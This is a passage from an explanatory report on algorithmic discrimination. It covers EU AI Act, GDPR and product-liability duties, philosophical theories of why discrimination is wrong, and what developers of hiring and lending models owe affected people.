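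An open list would let all these people sue, but companies would have to be ready to justify every distinction they draw. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius prefer a hybrid list, combined with exceptions that courts can extend. Judges could then recognise new kinds of unfairness, while the listed grounds would still give companies some guidance.

A hybrid list would probably help the resident of flat 4A more than the person disadvantaged by their browser. Letters in flat numbers may be more common in cheaper housing, so a court could compare poverty with the listed grounds. Browser choice has no history of prejudice or exclusion, so a court might well decide that it is not similar enough to those grounds. However, the Charter and the Convention mainly bind public bodies, so the closed list matters most against a private insurer.

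Courts sometimes interpret a closed list of protected grounds broadly. The Bologna judge treated union activity as a personal belief, a protected ground in the Italian law. The Court of Justice has since said that "religion or belief" in the EU directive does not cover trade-union convictions.

Closed lists of grounds also protect people poorly when the disadvantage comes from a combination of grounds. Suppose a screener advances 40% of majority women, 20% of majority men, 20% of minority women and 40% of minority men, with equal numbers in each group. The overall rate is 30% for women, men, the majority and the minority, so separate audits for sex and race would show no disparity, even though minority women advance at half the rate of majority women.

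In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice held that a rule that does not discriminate on either of two grounds alone cannot discriminate on the two combined. An Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension only if the couple had married or registered a civil partnership before the member turned 60, but Ireland did not recognise same-sex partnerships until the claimant was over 60. The Court found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation, so the claim failed. An EU directive on pay transparency now recognises combinations of sex with other grounds, but only for pay.

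### What the AI Act requires of a provider

The AI Act of 2024 regulates products before anyone has proved harm. It calls the developer the provider, and puts most duties on providers of "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or prices life and health insurance. The provider of the résumé screener would have five main duties:

- Data governance: it must use relevant and sufficiently representative data, examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.
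- Documentation: it must record how it built and tested the system, keep those records for ten years, and design the system to log its operation.
- Instructions: it must tell employers how accurate the system is and what its limits are, including, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- Human oversight: it must design the system so that a recruiter can understand its output, overrule it and resist relying on it too much.
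- Monitoring: it must follow the system's performance after sale and correct faults.

The data duties in *Article 10* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, begin with "the relevant design choices". These should include the choice of what a model is trained to predict. A provider that trained a health-care model to predict cost would have to consider whether cost is an equally good measure of need for every group.

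The Act requires a provider to take "appropriate" measures against the gap between 21% and 30%, but it does not set a maximum disparity or choose between the conflicting fairness metrics. Providers of hiring software may certify their own compliance without an outside auditor. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover (whichever is higher, for large companies), but rejected applicants receive none of the money. Public bodies that enforce equality law can obtain the documentation, but applicants have no general right to it.

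### Using sensitive data to find bias

A provider cannot compare results across ethnic groups without data on ethnicity, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally bans using such data. The ban also covers data on health, religion and sexual orientation, but not sex or age.

Article 4a of the AI Act, added in 2026, makes an exception that allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias. A provider of a high-risk system may use such data only as far as strictly necessary, and only if other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 4a AI Act*). The provider must also restrict access, limit sharing and delete the data in time, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick. Previously, only providers of high-risk systems had this permission, but the amendment extends it to other AI systems and models. The EU's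 data-protection authorities had urged lawmakers in January 2026 to define the exception narrowly, the National Law Review reported.

A provider that is allowed to use the data must still choose a lawful correction. The directives allow measures that compensate for past disadvantage, but in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. A lower cut-off for group B would be at least as hard to defend. Retraining the screener without career gaps as an input is safer because the new rule treats every applicant alike.

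### When the duties begin

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed them. Software for hiring, credit and other listed uses must now comply from 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The technical standards meant to explain how to comply were not ready.

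Orrick notes that a listed system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from these duties unless someone substantially modifies it afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A provider could therefore sell its screener early and then change it as little as possible. Wanting to keep the exemption would also discourage the provider from fixing a disparity. Discrimination law applies to the screener whether or not it is exempt.

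### Rights over automated decisions

The GDPR already gives affected people some rights against developers. Article 22 restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect someone. An organisation may use such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must also let the person contest the decision and have a human review it, unless it relies on a law with its own safeguards.

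In December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it when deciding whether to lend. SCHUFA, the German credit agency in the case, had argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. On that reading, neither SCHUFA nor the bank might have had to answer for the automated part. The ruling could also cover a developer that builds its own profiles of jobseekers and sells scores. It is less likely to cover a developer that only runs the software on an employer's instructions, because the GDPR then treats the employer as the main responsible party.

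In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data to reach such a decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the person may see.

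Such an explanation covers only one person, like the reasons American lenders must give, but it could still expose an inseparable proxy, such as points lost for maternity leave. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR. According to White & Case, these were still under negotiation when the AI Act amendments took effect in July 2026.

### Product liability

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for a defect even if it was not careless. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one too difficult to prove.

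The directive provides compensation for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data. Its preamble says that discrimination and purely financial loss do not trigger liability by themselves. An applicant who loses an interview because of the screener therefore has no claim under the directive, but a patient whose kidney disease worsened because a defective program underestimated their needs might have one. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier to prove, but it abandoned the plan in 2025, leaving those claims to national law.

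## When an algorithmic disparity is morally wrong

European and American law both leave some people without a claim, such as a customer who pays more for car insurance because their flat number includes a letter. Someone may still have wronged them. A person or company can also be liable without having wronged anyone, since legislators can have practical reasons to forbid conduct that is harmless in a particular case.

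Whether a disparity exists, whether it is wrong, and who is to blame are separate questions. Measurement can answer the first but cannot settle the second, which is a moral question. ProPublica and Northpointe, for example, used the same scores from Florida and still disagreed about whether COMPAS was fair. Blame must also be judged separately. Sick patients had reason to complain about the health-care program that predicted cost, even if its developer at first had no reason to suspect a problem. An employer who tries to exclude a group and fails deserves blame even though no disparity results.

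### Three test cases

Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and three cases bring out the differences.

In the first, a lender's model approves applicants who have savings and rejects the rest. It has no data on ethnicity and its records are accurate. The applicants come from a majority and from a minority that is poorer, largely because of past discrimination:

| Group | Applicants | Would repay | Approved | Approved and would repay |
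|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 1,000 | 900 | 750 | 720 |
| Minority | 1,000 | 800 | 500 | 450 |

In the second case, an insurer charges men €600 a year for car insurance and women €450, because those are the average costs of their claims.

The third example is adapted from *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman 2022). A hiring model rejects everyone who attended one small college because the few graduates of that college in the training data happened to be bad employees. Attending the college is unrelated to ability or to any protected characteristic.

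### Four accounts of the wrong

The law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *When is Discrimination Wrong?* that distinguishing between people is wrong when it demeans any of them, meaning that it treats them as having less worth than others. Whether an act demeans people depends on its social context, not on anyone's intent. A state that refuses to license drivers under 16 does not demean them, but a company that avoids hiring women between 20 and 40 plausibly does. Because intent isn't required, software can demean people too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* cites a study which found that searches for Black-sounding first names were 25% more likely to return a result about an arrest record. The weakness of Hellman's theory is that people disagree about what is demeaning, and a refused loan has no obvious social meaning.

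Benjamin Eidelson (2015), also a law professor, argues that some discrimination is wrong in itself because it disrespects people as persons. The decision-maker gives too little weight to their interests or to their capacity to run their own lives. This explains why contempt matters even when it does no extra harm. It also means that a model cannot commit the wrong, so critics have to examine the people who built it or chose to use it. Suppose a lender keeps a model that rejects minority applicants at a higher rate than the majority. If the lender would have replaced the model at once had the rates been reversed, it gives the minority's interests less weight.

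The Danish philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues instead that discrimination is bad because it makes people worse off. On his account, the harm counts for more if they were already badly off, and its weight is also adjusted for what they deserve. The account is easy to apply to software because it doesn't require examining anyone's attitude. But an employer with two equally qualified and equally poor applicants might pick the white one out of contempt for the other. The rejected applicant loses the same job they could have lost in a coin toss, yet the contemptuous choice seems worse. A defender can reply that contempt makes the employer a worse person without making the act worse, but few victims would find that convincing.

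In *Faces of Inequality*, Moreau argues that all wrongful discrimination fails to treat some people as the equals of others. This can happen in three ways, each of which is enough to make discrimination wrongful. It can unfairly subordinate people, placing their group below others. It can deny them a basic good, which is something they need in order to be equals in their society. It can also deny them a deliberative freedom to which they have a right. Moreau explains in *The Relevance of Deliberative Freedom* that this is the freedom to live without having to count one's own traits, or other people's assumptions about them, as drawbacks.

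Hellman (2020), in *Moreau's Pluralism about Discrimination*, discusses the strengths of this approach and some worries about it. She has objected that subordination seems to explain most of what makes discrimination wrong. Another difficulty is that the theory recognizes three wrongs and needs a reason to exclude being demeaned, which looks like a plausible fourth.

Applied to the test cases, the accounts give roughly these answers:

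| What makes discrimination wrong | Loan model | Insurance price | College rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| It demeans | Probably not wrong | Not wrong, as men have no history of inferior status | Not wrong |
| It shows disrespect | Wrong only if people at the lender disregard the minority's interests | Wrong if the insurer ignores evidence of how each person drives | Not wrong |
| It harms the badly off | Wrong, unless the loans would ruin the borrowers | Little wrong, except for poor men | Depends on how badly off the graduates are |
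| It subordinates, or denies a freedom or basic good | Probably wrong | Unclear, as sex becomes a literal cost | Not wrong, unless it shuts people out of work |

The answers for insurance would change if women paid more, as they did in the *Manhart* pension case. Those women earned less than men on average and belonged to a group that employers had long treated as inferior, so Hellman and Moreau would have more grounds to object, even though the predictions were just as accurate.

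### An accurate model in an unjust society

The loan model is the hardest case for the theories about demeaning and disrespect, because many people find the disparity troubling even though nobody intended it and the data are correct. Hellman and Eidelson have each since proposed an explanation that does not depend on insult or attitude.

Hellman (2023) argues in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that a decision can compound an earlier injustice. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm*, a report of one of her talks, gives her example of a woman who applies for life insurance after suffering domestic abuse. Abuse raises her risk of dying, so an insurer that charged her more would be relying on accurate evidence, but it would also be making her pay for what someone else did to her. More accurate data would not help, because the evidence is already accurate. Similarly,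 a lender that denies loans to members of a minority because of the group's poverty leaves them even worse off.

In a 2020 draft, Hellman distinguishes the duty not to add to a past injustice from two other duties that the injustice might create: to compensate the victims and to build fairer institutions. A lender may have neither of those two duties and still have a reason not to add to the wrong. Heavy losses for the lender could outweigh that reason.

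Eidelson (2021) argues in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* that the main problem with a disparity is its future effects. Inequality is especially damaging when it tracks a visible trait such as race. If fewer members of a group have a skill, employers start to use membership as a quick test for it. Members then gain less from training, so fewer of them train, and the stereotype becomes more accurate. Segregation spreads the damage, because people who live and socialise together share the effects of one another's lost jobs and loans. Stigma makes the rest of society less likely to help. Choosing people accurately on merit reinforces this cycle whenever the groups have had unequal opportunities.

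Imperfect prediction usually makes matters worse. A lender who knew the future would approve 900 people from the majority and 800 from the minority, a ratio of 0.89. The loan model's ratio is only 0.67. It recognises 80% of the majority's good borrowers but 56% of the minority's, because good borrowers in the minority are less likely to have savings. Eidelson expects this in general: members of a disadvantaged group who would do well tend to look less promising on paper. (The earlier hiring example, in which a perfect model had the widest gap, assumed that good applicants were equally easy to recognise in both groups.)

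Two variations on the case show how the explanations differ. If a flood had made the minority poor, without any injustice, only Eidelson's reason would apply. If a member of the majority had no savings because a former employer had cheated her of her wages, only Hellman's reason would apply to her. The explanations also differ about who can complain. Hellman holds that the lender wrongs the individual it rejects. Eidelson objects to the effect on society. In Eidelson's view, the rejected applicant benefits from anti-discrimination law because lending to her would help to break the pattern.

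Eidelson argues that his explanation is better, and it does fit disparate impact law more closely. Courts compare selection rates and do not ask how each rejected applicant came to be disadvantaged. A developer can also measure a pattern, though they can rarely trace the history of one person's bank balance. But his explanation cannot account for the abused woman's complaint, which seems just as strong without mentioning her sex, race or neighbourhood. The two reasons are compatible, and both apply to the loan model.

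### A rule with no reason behind it

Creel and Hellman argue that the graduates of the small college were not wronged, at least if only one employer uses the model. Most people would still be angry to lose a job because of an accident in a dataset.

They consider several meanings of "arbitrary" and settle on calling a decision arbitrary when it serves the decision-maker's own aims badly. The college rule fits this definition because the employer wants good staff and the rule makes it miss some. But an applicant who complains on this ground is claiming that the employer owes her a duty to pursue its own interests efficiently, and it is hard to see why it would. They allow exceptions, such as when an employer has promised to use certain criteria. Their conclusion matches American employment law, which generally lets an employer use a pointless test as long as no protected group suffers from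 it.

The position changes when many employers use the same model. Suppose that each of five employers wrongly rejects 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, one qualified applicant in 100,000 loses all five jobs. If they share one model, one in ten does, although each employer is as accurate as before. Creel and Hellman regard this exclusion from a whole range of opportunities as the real wrong. Such exclusion needs a justification, and there is none if the rule is arbitrary. They report that more than a third of the 100 largest US companies used the same vendor, HireVue, to screen candidates.

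More competition between vendors might not be enough, because models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes. Medical models, for example, are trained disproportionately on data from patients in California, Massachusetts and New York. So Creel and Hellman also suggest adding some randomness to decisions, so that a person whom one employer rejects by mistake has a chance with the next.

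Whether this wrong is discrimination is debatable. Discrimination is usually defined as concerning groups that matter across social life, so treating people differently by the length of their toenails would not count, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on discrimination. Eidelson rejects that requirement. The graduates have a complaint under either view, because they have lost access to work. An audit that compares groups would miss this wrong, since the college rule could reject the same people everywhere while keeping every ratio between groups at 1.00.

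### Treating people as individuals

A careful male driver might object that the insurer judged him by his sex, and not by how he drives, when it set his price. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Manhart*, saying that Title VII does not let employers treat people "as simply components of a racial, religious, sexual, or national class".

The strongest objection to this complaint is that all prediction generalises. An insurer can't observe how a new customer will drive next year, so it has to look at what happened to people who resemble him. An interviewer impressed by a confident answer is also generalising, less carefully, from how confident people have turned out before. If judging someone by a group is wrong, every prediction is wrong, and replacing the model with a person would not help.

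One reply is that the insurer should use narrower groups. Suppose that a device in the car distinguishes careful drivers, who cost €300 a year, from reckless ones, who cost €1,200. A third of men and a sixth of women are reckless, which produces the averages of €600 and €450. Under sex-based pricing, a careful man pays twice what he costs and a reckless woman pays much less than she costs. With the device, each pays according to how they drive, and sex adds no information.

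Grouping drivers by how carefully they drive is more accurate, but "careful drivers" is still a group, and some of its members will crash. Eidelson calls this treating people as individuals in a thin sense, and points out that one can treat dogs the same way by testing each animal instead of banning a breed. Whether it is worth doing depends on how much the tests cost and how much harm the mistakes cause.

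Eidelson's *Treating People as Individuals* (2013) offers a better reply, which does not ask anyone to stop generalising. On this view, people are individuals in a morally important sense because they partly shape their own lives through their choices. In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, Eidelson concludes that respecting people as individuals means giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices where it is relevant and available. An employer fails to do this if it rejects a man for an old conviction and ignores clear evidence that he has reformed. By this standard, the insurer wrongs the careful driver if it sets his price by sex despite having his driving record, but not if it has no such record and could not reasonably get one.

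Respect in this sense requires a decision-maker to consider information, and never requires ignoring facts that are true and relevant. Using someone's race is therefore not disrespectful in itself, and may even be necessary. If supervisors give Black staff lower ratings for equal work, an employer has to know an employee's race to understand what a rating of 60 shows about that person's efforts. Eidelson accepts that social convention can still make a racial distinction insulting, as it does certain gestures.

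His theory is harder to apply to a model than to a manager. Someone may have no savings because of a choice, a low wage or a sick parent, and the lender's data may not distinguish between them. The theory also seems to give companies a reason to collect ever more detail about how people live, and people may resent that more than a crude generalisation.

Other philosophers doubt that individual treatment is always desirable. Airports screen every passenger's bags even though some passengers pose almost no risk, and most people think this is fairer than singling out the most likely suspects. Frederick Schauer, who developed the argument that all decisions generalise, thinks equality sometimes requires people to ignore real differences.

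The complaint about individual treatment does not explain what is wrong with a disparity. Once the device is fitted, the insurer has fully resolved the careful man's complaint. Yet men still pay €600 on average and women €450, because men are twice as likely as women to pay the higher price.

### Anticlassification and antisubordination

Lawyers similarly disagree about the purpose of discrimination law. Under anticlassification, the law should stop decision-makers from sorting people by race or another protected characteristic. Under antisubordination, it should stop them from entrenching the low position of a disadvantaged group, even if that means considering who belongs to it.

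The insurance price breaks the first principle, the loan model breaks the second, and the college rule breaks neither. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the European Court of Justice applied the first principle to insurance by striking down an exception that had let insurers charge men and women different prices. The second principle more easily explains the American ban on disparate impact, though the Supreme Court has moved towards the first in cases such as the New Haven firefighters' case.

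Supporters of anticlassification usually appeal to the duty to treat people as individuals. If Eidelson is right about what that duty involves, it supports their view much less than they suppose. Moreau objects that if the wrong lies in sorting people by an irrelevant trait, a university that rejects a white student to make room for a disadvantaged minority wrongs him in the same way as one that rejects a Black student to keep its classes white. Some people accept that conclusion, but it separates discrimination from inequality, and the stated purpose of most discrimination laws is to address inequality. Antisubordination has the opposite difficulty, because it offers little to a careful driver whose group is not disadvantaged.

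Chien and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers have concentrated on anticlassification. The obvious way to apply it is to leave the protected characteristic out of the model and use the same cut-off for everyone. The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a related measure, which requires a score to mean the same thing for each group, because otherwise the decision-maker treats people differently based on their group.

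In the loan example, these two requirements conflict. Of the 1,250 people with savings, 1,170 would repay, so a model that does not use group membership gives each of them a 93.6% chance of repaying. The actual repayment rates among people with savings are 96% for the majority and 90% for the minority. To make the score mean the same for both groups, the lender would have to include group membership in the model, which would lower the score of every minority applicant with savings.

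Leaving sex or race out of a model's inputs may not stop the model from using it. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann argue that social expectations are part of what sex and race are. If being steered towards mathematics is part of being male in a given society, a model that rewards mathematics degrees is already using sex. Not everyone accepts this view, but a developer who claims that a model ignores sex is relying on a rival view that is also open to dispute.

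Antisubordination tends to support equal selection rates, or equal error rates where mistakes hold a disadvantaged group back. Seth Lazar and Jake Stone, for instance, call a model unfair if it works less well for a disadvantaged group and the developer could improve it without unreasonably burdening others. That would count against the loan model if the developer could use other data, such as records of on-time rent payments, to identify more of the minority's good borrowers.

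If no such data exist, the lender could equalise the approval rates by lending to 250 more members of the minority, all without savings. Of these, 175 would repay and 75 would default. Eidelson admits that such loans could do the group more harm than good if enough borrowers went bankrupt, and his own argument would then support the original model.

Which error rate matters depends on how the score is used. If a judge uses a high-risk score to keep defendants in jail, those wrongly rated high-risk are harmed. If a city uses the same score to offer them housing or job training, they benefit. A higher rate of false alarms for Black defendants is therefore a grievance in the first case but perhaps an advantage in the second, even though the model and its errors are the same.

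Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. For example, if the lender lets the 75 borrowers who default reschedule their payments, equal approval rates may help the minority build up savings, but if it takes their homes after two missed payments, the same rates may leave the minority poorer than before.

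## What developers owe affected people beyond the law

Even when a disparity is wrong, it may be unclear whether the developer must do anything about it. The developer of the résumé screener never meets the applicants, has promised them nothing and may have broken no law. But legal liability is mostly about who must pay compensation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* points out that focusing only on liability leaves out other parts of responsibility, such as having to answer for what one has done.

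### Why a developer owes anything to a stranger

Few people would dispute that a carmaker owes pedestrians working brakes, even though only the driver paid for them, because faulty brakes could injure or kill a pedestrian. The comparison with hiring is imperfect, since no applicant is entitled to the job. But if a screening tool rejects one group more often than another, and that disparity wrongs the rejected applicants, the tool's developer has helped to wrong them.

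The reasons for a duty are harder to apply when several developers share the work. Suppose an AI laboratory trains a general-purpose language model, a software company adapts it to screen résumés, and an employer buys the result. The laboratory and the software company are both developers.

The software company contributes directly to any disparity because it chose what the screener predicts. The laboratory that supplied the model only enables the disparity. It can also argue that the software company would otherwise have used a rival's model, but that excuse is weak because every rival could make it too. Still, enabling harm cannot be enough to create a duty, because then the firm that supplies the electricity would also have one.

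The laboratory differs from the electricity firm because it can foresee the harm. It knows that customers use its model on résumés, and published tests have shown that language models can respond to names that signal race or sex. The laboratory cannot foresee the disparity in one employer's vacancies, but the software company can test for it. The software company is also the one moving the model to a new setting, and Chien and colleagues mention the "portability trap", the mistake of doing so without understanding the risks.

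What each company can do depends on what it knows and controls. Only the laboratory knows in detail how it trained the model, while the software company sets the instructions and the target. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on people who build AI, found that this split causes problems in practice. Laboratories may lack data on how people use their models, and the companies that build on those models may know little about their design. The laboratory and the software company therefore owe each other information, in addition to what they owe applicants.

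Profit alone is a poor reason to say that developers owe affected people more than the law requires, because a laboratory that gives its model away can do as much damage as one that charges for it. Profit matters more to how much a company should spend on meeting that duty. If testing a hiring screener for discrimination costs $50,000 a year and the screener handles a million applications in that time, the test adds five cents to each. A company that charges employers a dollar per application can hardly call that unreasonable.

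Professional roles are another source of duties, but mainly for individuals. An engineer who has accepted a professional code has a reason to object when a manager ignores a disparity. But nobody needs a licence to build a model, so professional roles cannot be the source of every developer's duties.

The most convincing view is that a developer owes affected people reasonable care when it contributes to a foreseeable wrong that it could help to prevent. The software company clearly meets this condition. The laboratory meets it for general biases in its model and for obvious misuses, but not for every choice its customers make.

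### The problem of many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, partly because so many people contribute to each system. She drew on Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if their faulty action caused it. With software, the person whose work directly caused the harm may not have made the important decision.

Nissenbaum and three co-authors returned to the problem in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which describes four levels at which it arises. No single person in a company makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate parts, each program depends on others, and the hardware can fail too. Machine learning makes this worse because one team may define the task, another train the model and a third monitor it, and all of them may be building on another company's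 model.

Workday's defence that it is only a vendor is an argument of this kind. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, according to Bot Mutiny.

Part of this problem is a lack of evidence, which companies can often fix. Cooper and colleagues consider it technically challenging but possible to trace a harm back through a pre-trained model. Suppose an expert reruns the screener's 1,000 applications, changing one component at a time. The gap in selection rates falls from nine percentage points to six with another laboratory's model, and to five with the original model and corrected ratings from supervisors. The laboratory and the software company both contributed to the gap, and either could have reduced it without the other's help.

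A person who contributes to a harm is no less responsible because others contributed too. If five people push a parked car into a river when any four of them could have done it, each is still responsible, even though the car would have gone in without their help.

Cooper and colleagues also use the political scientist Mark Bovens's account of accountability, in which someone must explain their conduct to a forum that can question and perhaps punish them. The forum might be a regulator, a journalist or the people harmed. Under this view, a company may have to answer for a harm because it is best placed to explain it, even if someone else made the mistake. Companies that build a product together can agree in advance who will test which part. If they do not, they are partly responsible when nobody can later explain a disparity.

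A vendor may not be legally liable for criteria that an employer chose, as the spreadsheet example in the Workday case showed. Moral responsibility is less clearly divided. A developer that offers a setting it knows will exclude most older applicants should at least warn the employer, even if the employer is free to choose that setting.

### What a developer can foresee

Even a developer who worked alone might not be responsible for what a learning system does, if the argument in *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) is right. Matthias holds that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. In one of his examples, a lift that keeps learning from the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have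 predicted this. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly be held responsible in such cases, and that society must either do without these machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or find a way to deal with the gap.

A typical screener is easier to control than the lift, because it stops learning before employers use it and the developer can test the version they will use. Its disparities are also easier to predict, because they are statistical patterns. Matthias concedes in a footnote that makers can predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, but he says this does not help because a good average does not rule out a particular error. That is a fair point about a single error, such as stranding an executive, but a developer can use statistical prediction to foresee a disparity.

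The developer can estimate from the results for 1,000 applicants that the true gap in the screener's selection rates is probably between about 4 and 14 percentage points. If 10,000 similar people from group B apply, roughly 400 to 1,400 fewer will advance than would at group A's rate. The developer can correct the model without knowing in advance who those people are.

Developers sometimes excuse errors as an unavoidable part of machine learning. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector with an expected accuracy of 94%, whose developers could dismiss each mistake as one of the expected 6%. But a single accuracy figure can hide a much higher error rate for one group, such as patients with darker skin. Some errors may be unavoidable, but that does not mean one group must suffer most of them.

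A developer also makes choices before the model does anything. Matthias acknowledges in another footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without adequate warnings. According to an article on AIhub, blaming a system's "autonomous nature" draws scrutiny away from the human decisions in training and deployment. Matthias answers that modern societies cannot manage without learning machines. That may be true of planetary exploration, but employers can hire people without a screening system that nobody can test.

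A smaller gap in responsibility remains when a developer tests a hiring screener carefully and it still wrongly rejects an applicant because of a rare surname. Blaming the developer would be unfair, but the developer should still correct the fault and help the applicant, just as a careful driver who hits a cyclist should stop and help. The gap would be wider if the screener retrained itself every night on recruiters' choices. Even then, the developer chose that design and could require each new version to pass a test before employers use it.

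### What the duties require in practice

The same duties look different for the software company that builds the screener and for the laboratory behind its language model:

| Duty | Software company | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Question the target | Ask what supervisors' ratings measure and whom they might undervalue | Ask which kinds of answer its training rewards |
| Test by group | Compare selection rates and errors for each type of job | Test responses to signs of race, sex, age and disability |
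| Document limits | State which jobs and groups the tests covered | State known biases and untested uses |
| Refuse unsuitable uses | Decline jobs for which the scores do not predict good work | Ban unreviewed rejections and act on breaches |
| Monitor after release | Collect results from employers and retest each update | Collect reports of bias and warn customers of changes |
| Give reasons and a way to contest | Show employers why a score was low and let them correct it | Keep old versions so that others can reproduce a score |
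| Repair harm | Correct the screener and help employers find the people it wrongly rejected | Correct the model and alert affected customers |

Monitoring is difficult if the developer has no access to the results. CDF Labor Law (2026) reports that in May 2026 the court in the Workday case refused to make the company produce its customers' applicant data, because its standard contract says the customers own that data. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, adds that the data are in password-protected accounts that Workday is not free to access. But a developer usually drafts its own contracts, so it can ask for a right to summary figures. The numbers of people from each group who applied and advanced would be enough to calculate selection rates, and would not identify anyone.

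Applicants deal with the employer, so the employer has to run any appeal, but the developer must make an appeal possible. Suppose the screener marks down an applicant for a two-year career gap that she spent caring for a parent. For an appeal to help her, she has to know that the gap counted against her so that she can explain it, and a recruiter has to be able to rescore or override the result.

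Repair can also go further than a court would order. The software company could identify the 18 people from group B whom the version that does not use career gaps would have added, and the employer could invite them to interview for the next vacancy.

The extent of these duties depends on the developer's resources and how much harm its product could do. A student who publishes a small experimental model owes its users a clear warning about its limits, but can hardly monitor everyone who downloads it. A company whose screening tool determines who gets an interview at thousands of employers should do everything in the table.

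### Professional codes and laboratory policies

The best-known code for people who work in computing is the Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. The code, last revised in 2018, covers several of these duties. Members must avoid discrimination on a long list of grounds, including union membership and "any other inappropriate factor", so the code protects groups that many statutes leave out. Members who cause harm unintentionally must undo or reduce it as far as possible.

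The ACM code also answers Matthias, by treating unpredictability as a reason for more care. It calls for extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning, and says that if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers must reassess them frequently or not deploy it. But the code binds individual members, not their employers, and its strongest sanction is expulsion, which has little effect on an engineer who never joined.

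AI laboratories set conditions for their customers in usage policies. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bans customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas, including employment, housing and credit, without human review. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 lists résumé screening as a high-risk use. For such uses, a qualified professional must review the decision, and the customer must disclose that it uses AI.

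These policies are more specific than the ACM code about hiring and easier to enforce, since a laboratory can cut off a customer's access, but they cover less of what developers owe affected people. They rely heavily on human review, although people in the University of Washington experiment tended to follow a biased recommendation. Anthropic's two requirements do not include comparing results by group. The company said in 2025 that these requirements apply when a model's output reaches consumers, not in dealings between businesses, so they might not cover a screener that shows its scores only to recruiters.

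Both policies leave most of the work to the customer. That is reasonable for choices that only the customer can make, such as the cut-off for a particular job, but a customer cannot retrain the laboratory's model. A rejected applicant also cannot enforce a contract between the laboratory and the software company.

### What practitioners think they owe, and what stops them

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners, published between 2019 and August 2025. Of these, 106 used interviews, averaging 27 participants, and 28 used surveys, averaging about 200. In the earlier studies, many participants had never tested a model for bias. Some were told to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. In studies published after 2023, many participants described regular testing procedures, and some now consider bias when they first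 define the problem.

Practitioners seem to recognise a moral duty. In one survey in the review, they were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the American public leaned towards safety and privacy. But in four studies that compared how practitioners rank different values, privacy came first each time. Deng and colleagues connect this with privacy laws, so practitioners' sense of what they owe may partly reflect what the law already requires.

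Most of the evidence is what people said about their own work, and those who volunteer to discuss ethics may care about it more than their colleagues do. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies were about older kinds of machine learning, so they are weaker evidence about general-purpose models.

Developers who know about a duty often lack the means to carry it out. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave this work low priority, leaving too few staff and too little time. Start-ups found the work especially hard. In fields that discrimination law already covers, including recruitment and finance, companies often made bias testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone qualified to do it.

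Lack of knowledge was almost as common a problem. Some practitioners thought they could remove bias by deleting the data on sex. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then used the results to justify the model.

For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 practitioners who between them had experience in 23 countries. Some at first confused fairness with accuracy. Model performance, deadlines and missing features often took priority over fairness, and practitioners documented fairness requirements inconsistently. The paper treats income and credit scores as legitimate inputs that do not inherently lead to biased outcomes. A developer who accepted that could easily overlook proxies.

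These obstacles excuse some people more than others. An engineer given two days to test a screener has done little wrong if they miss a disparity. The manager who allowed only two days and the executives who rewarded early release have less of an excuse.

### Does legal advice discourage testing?

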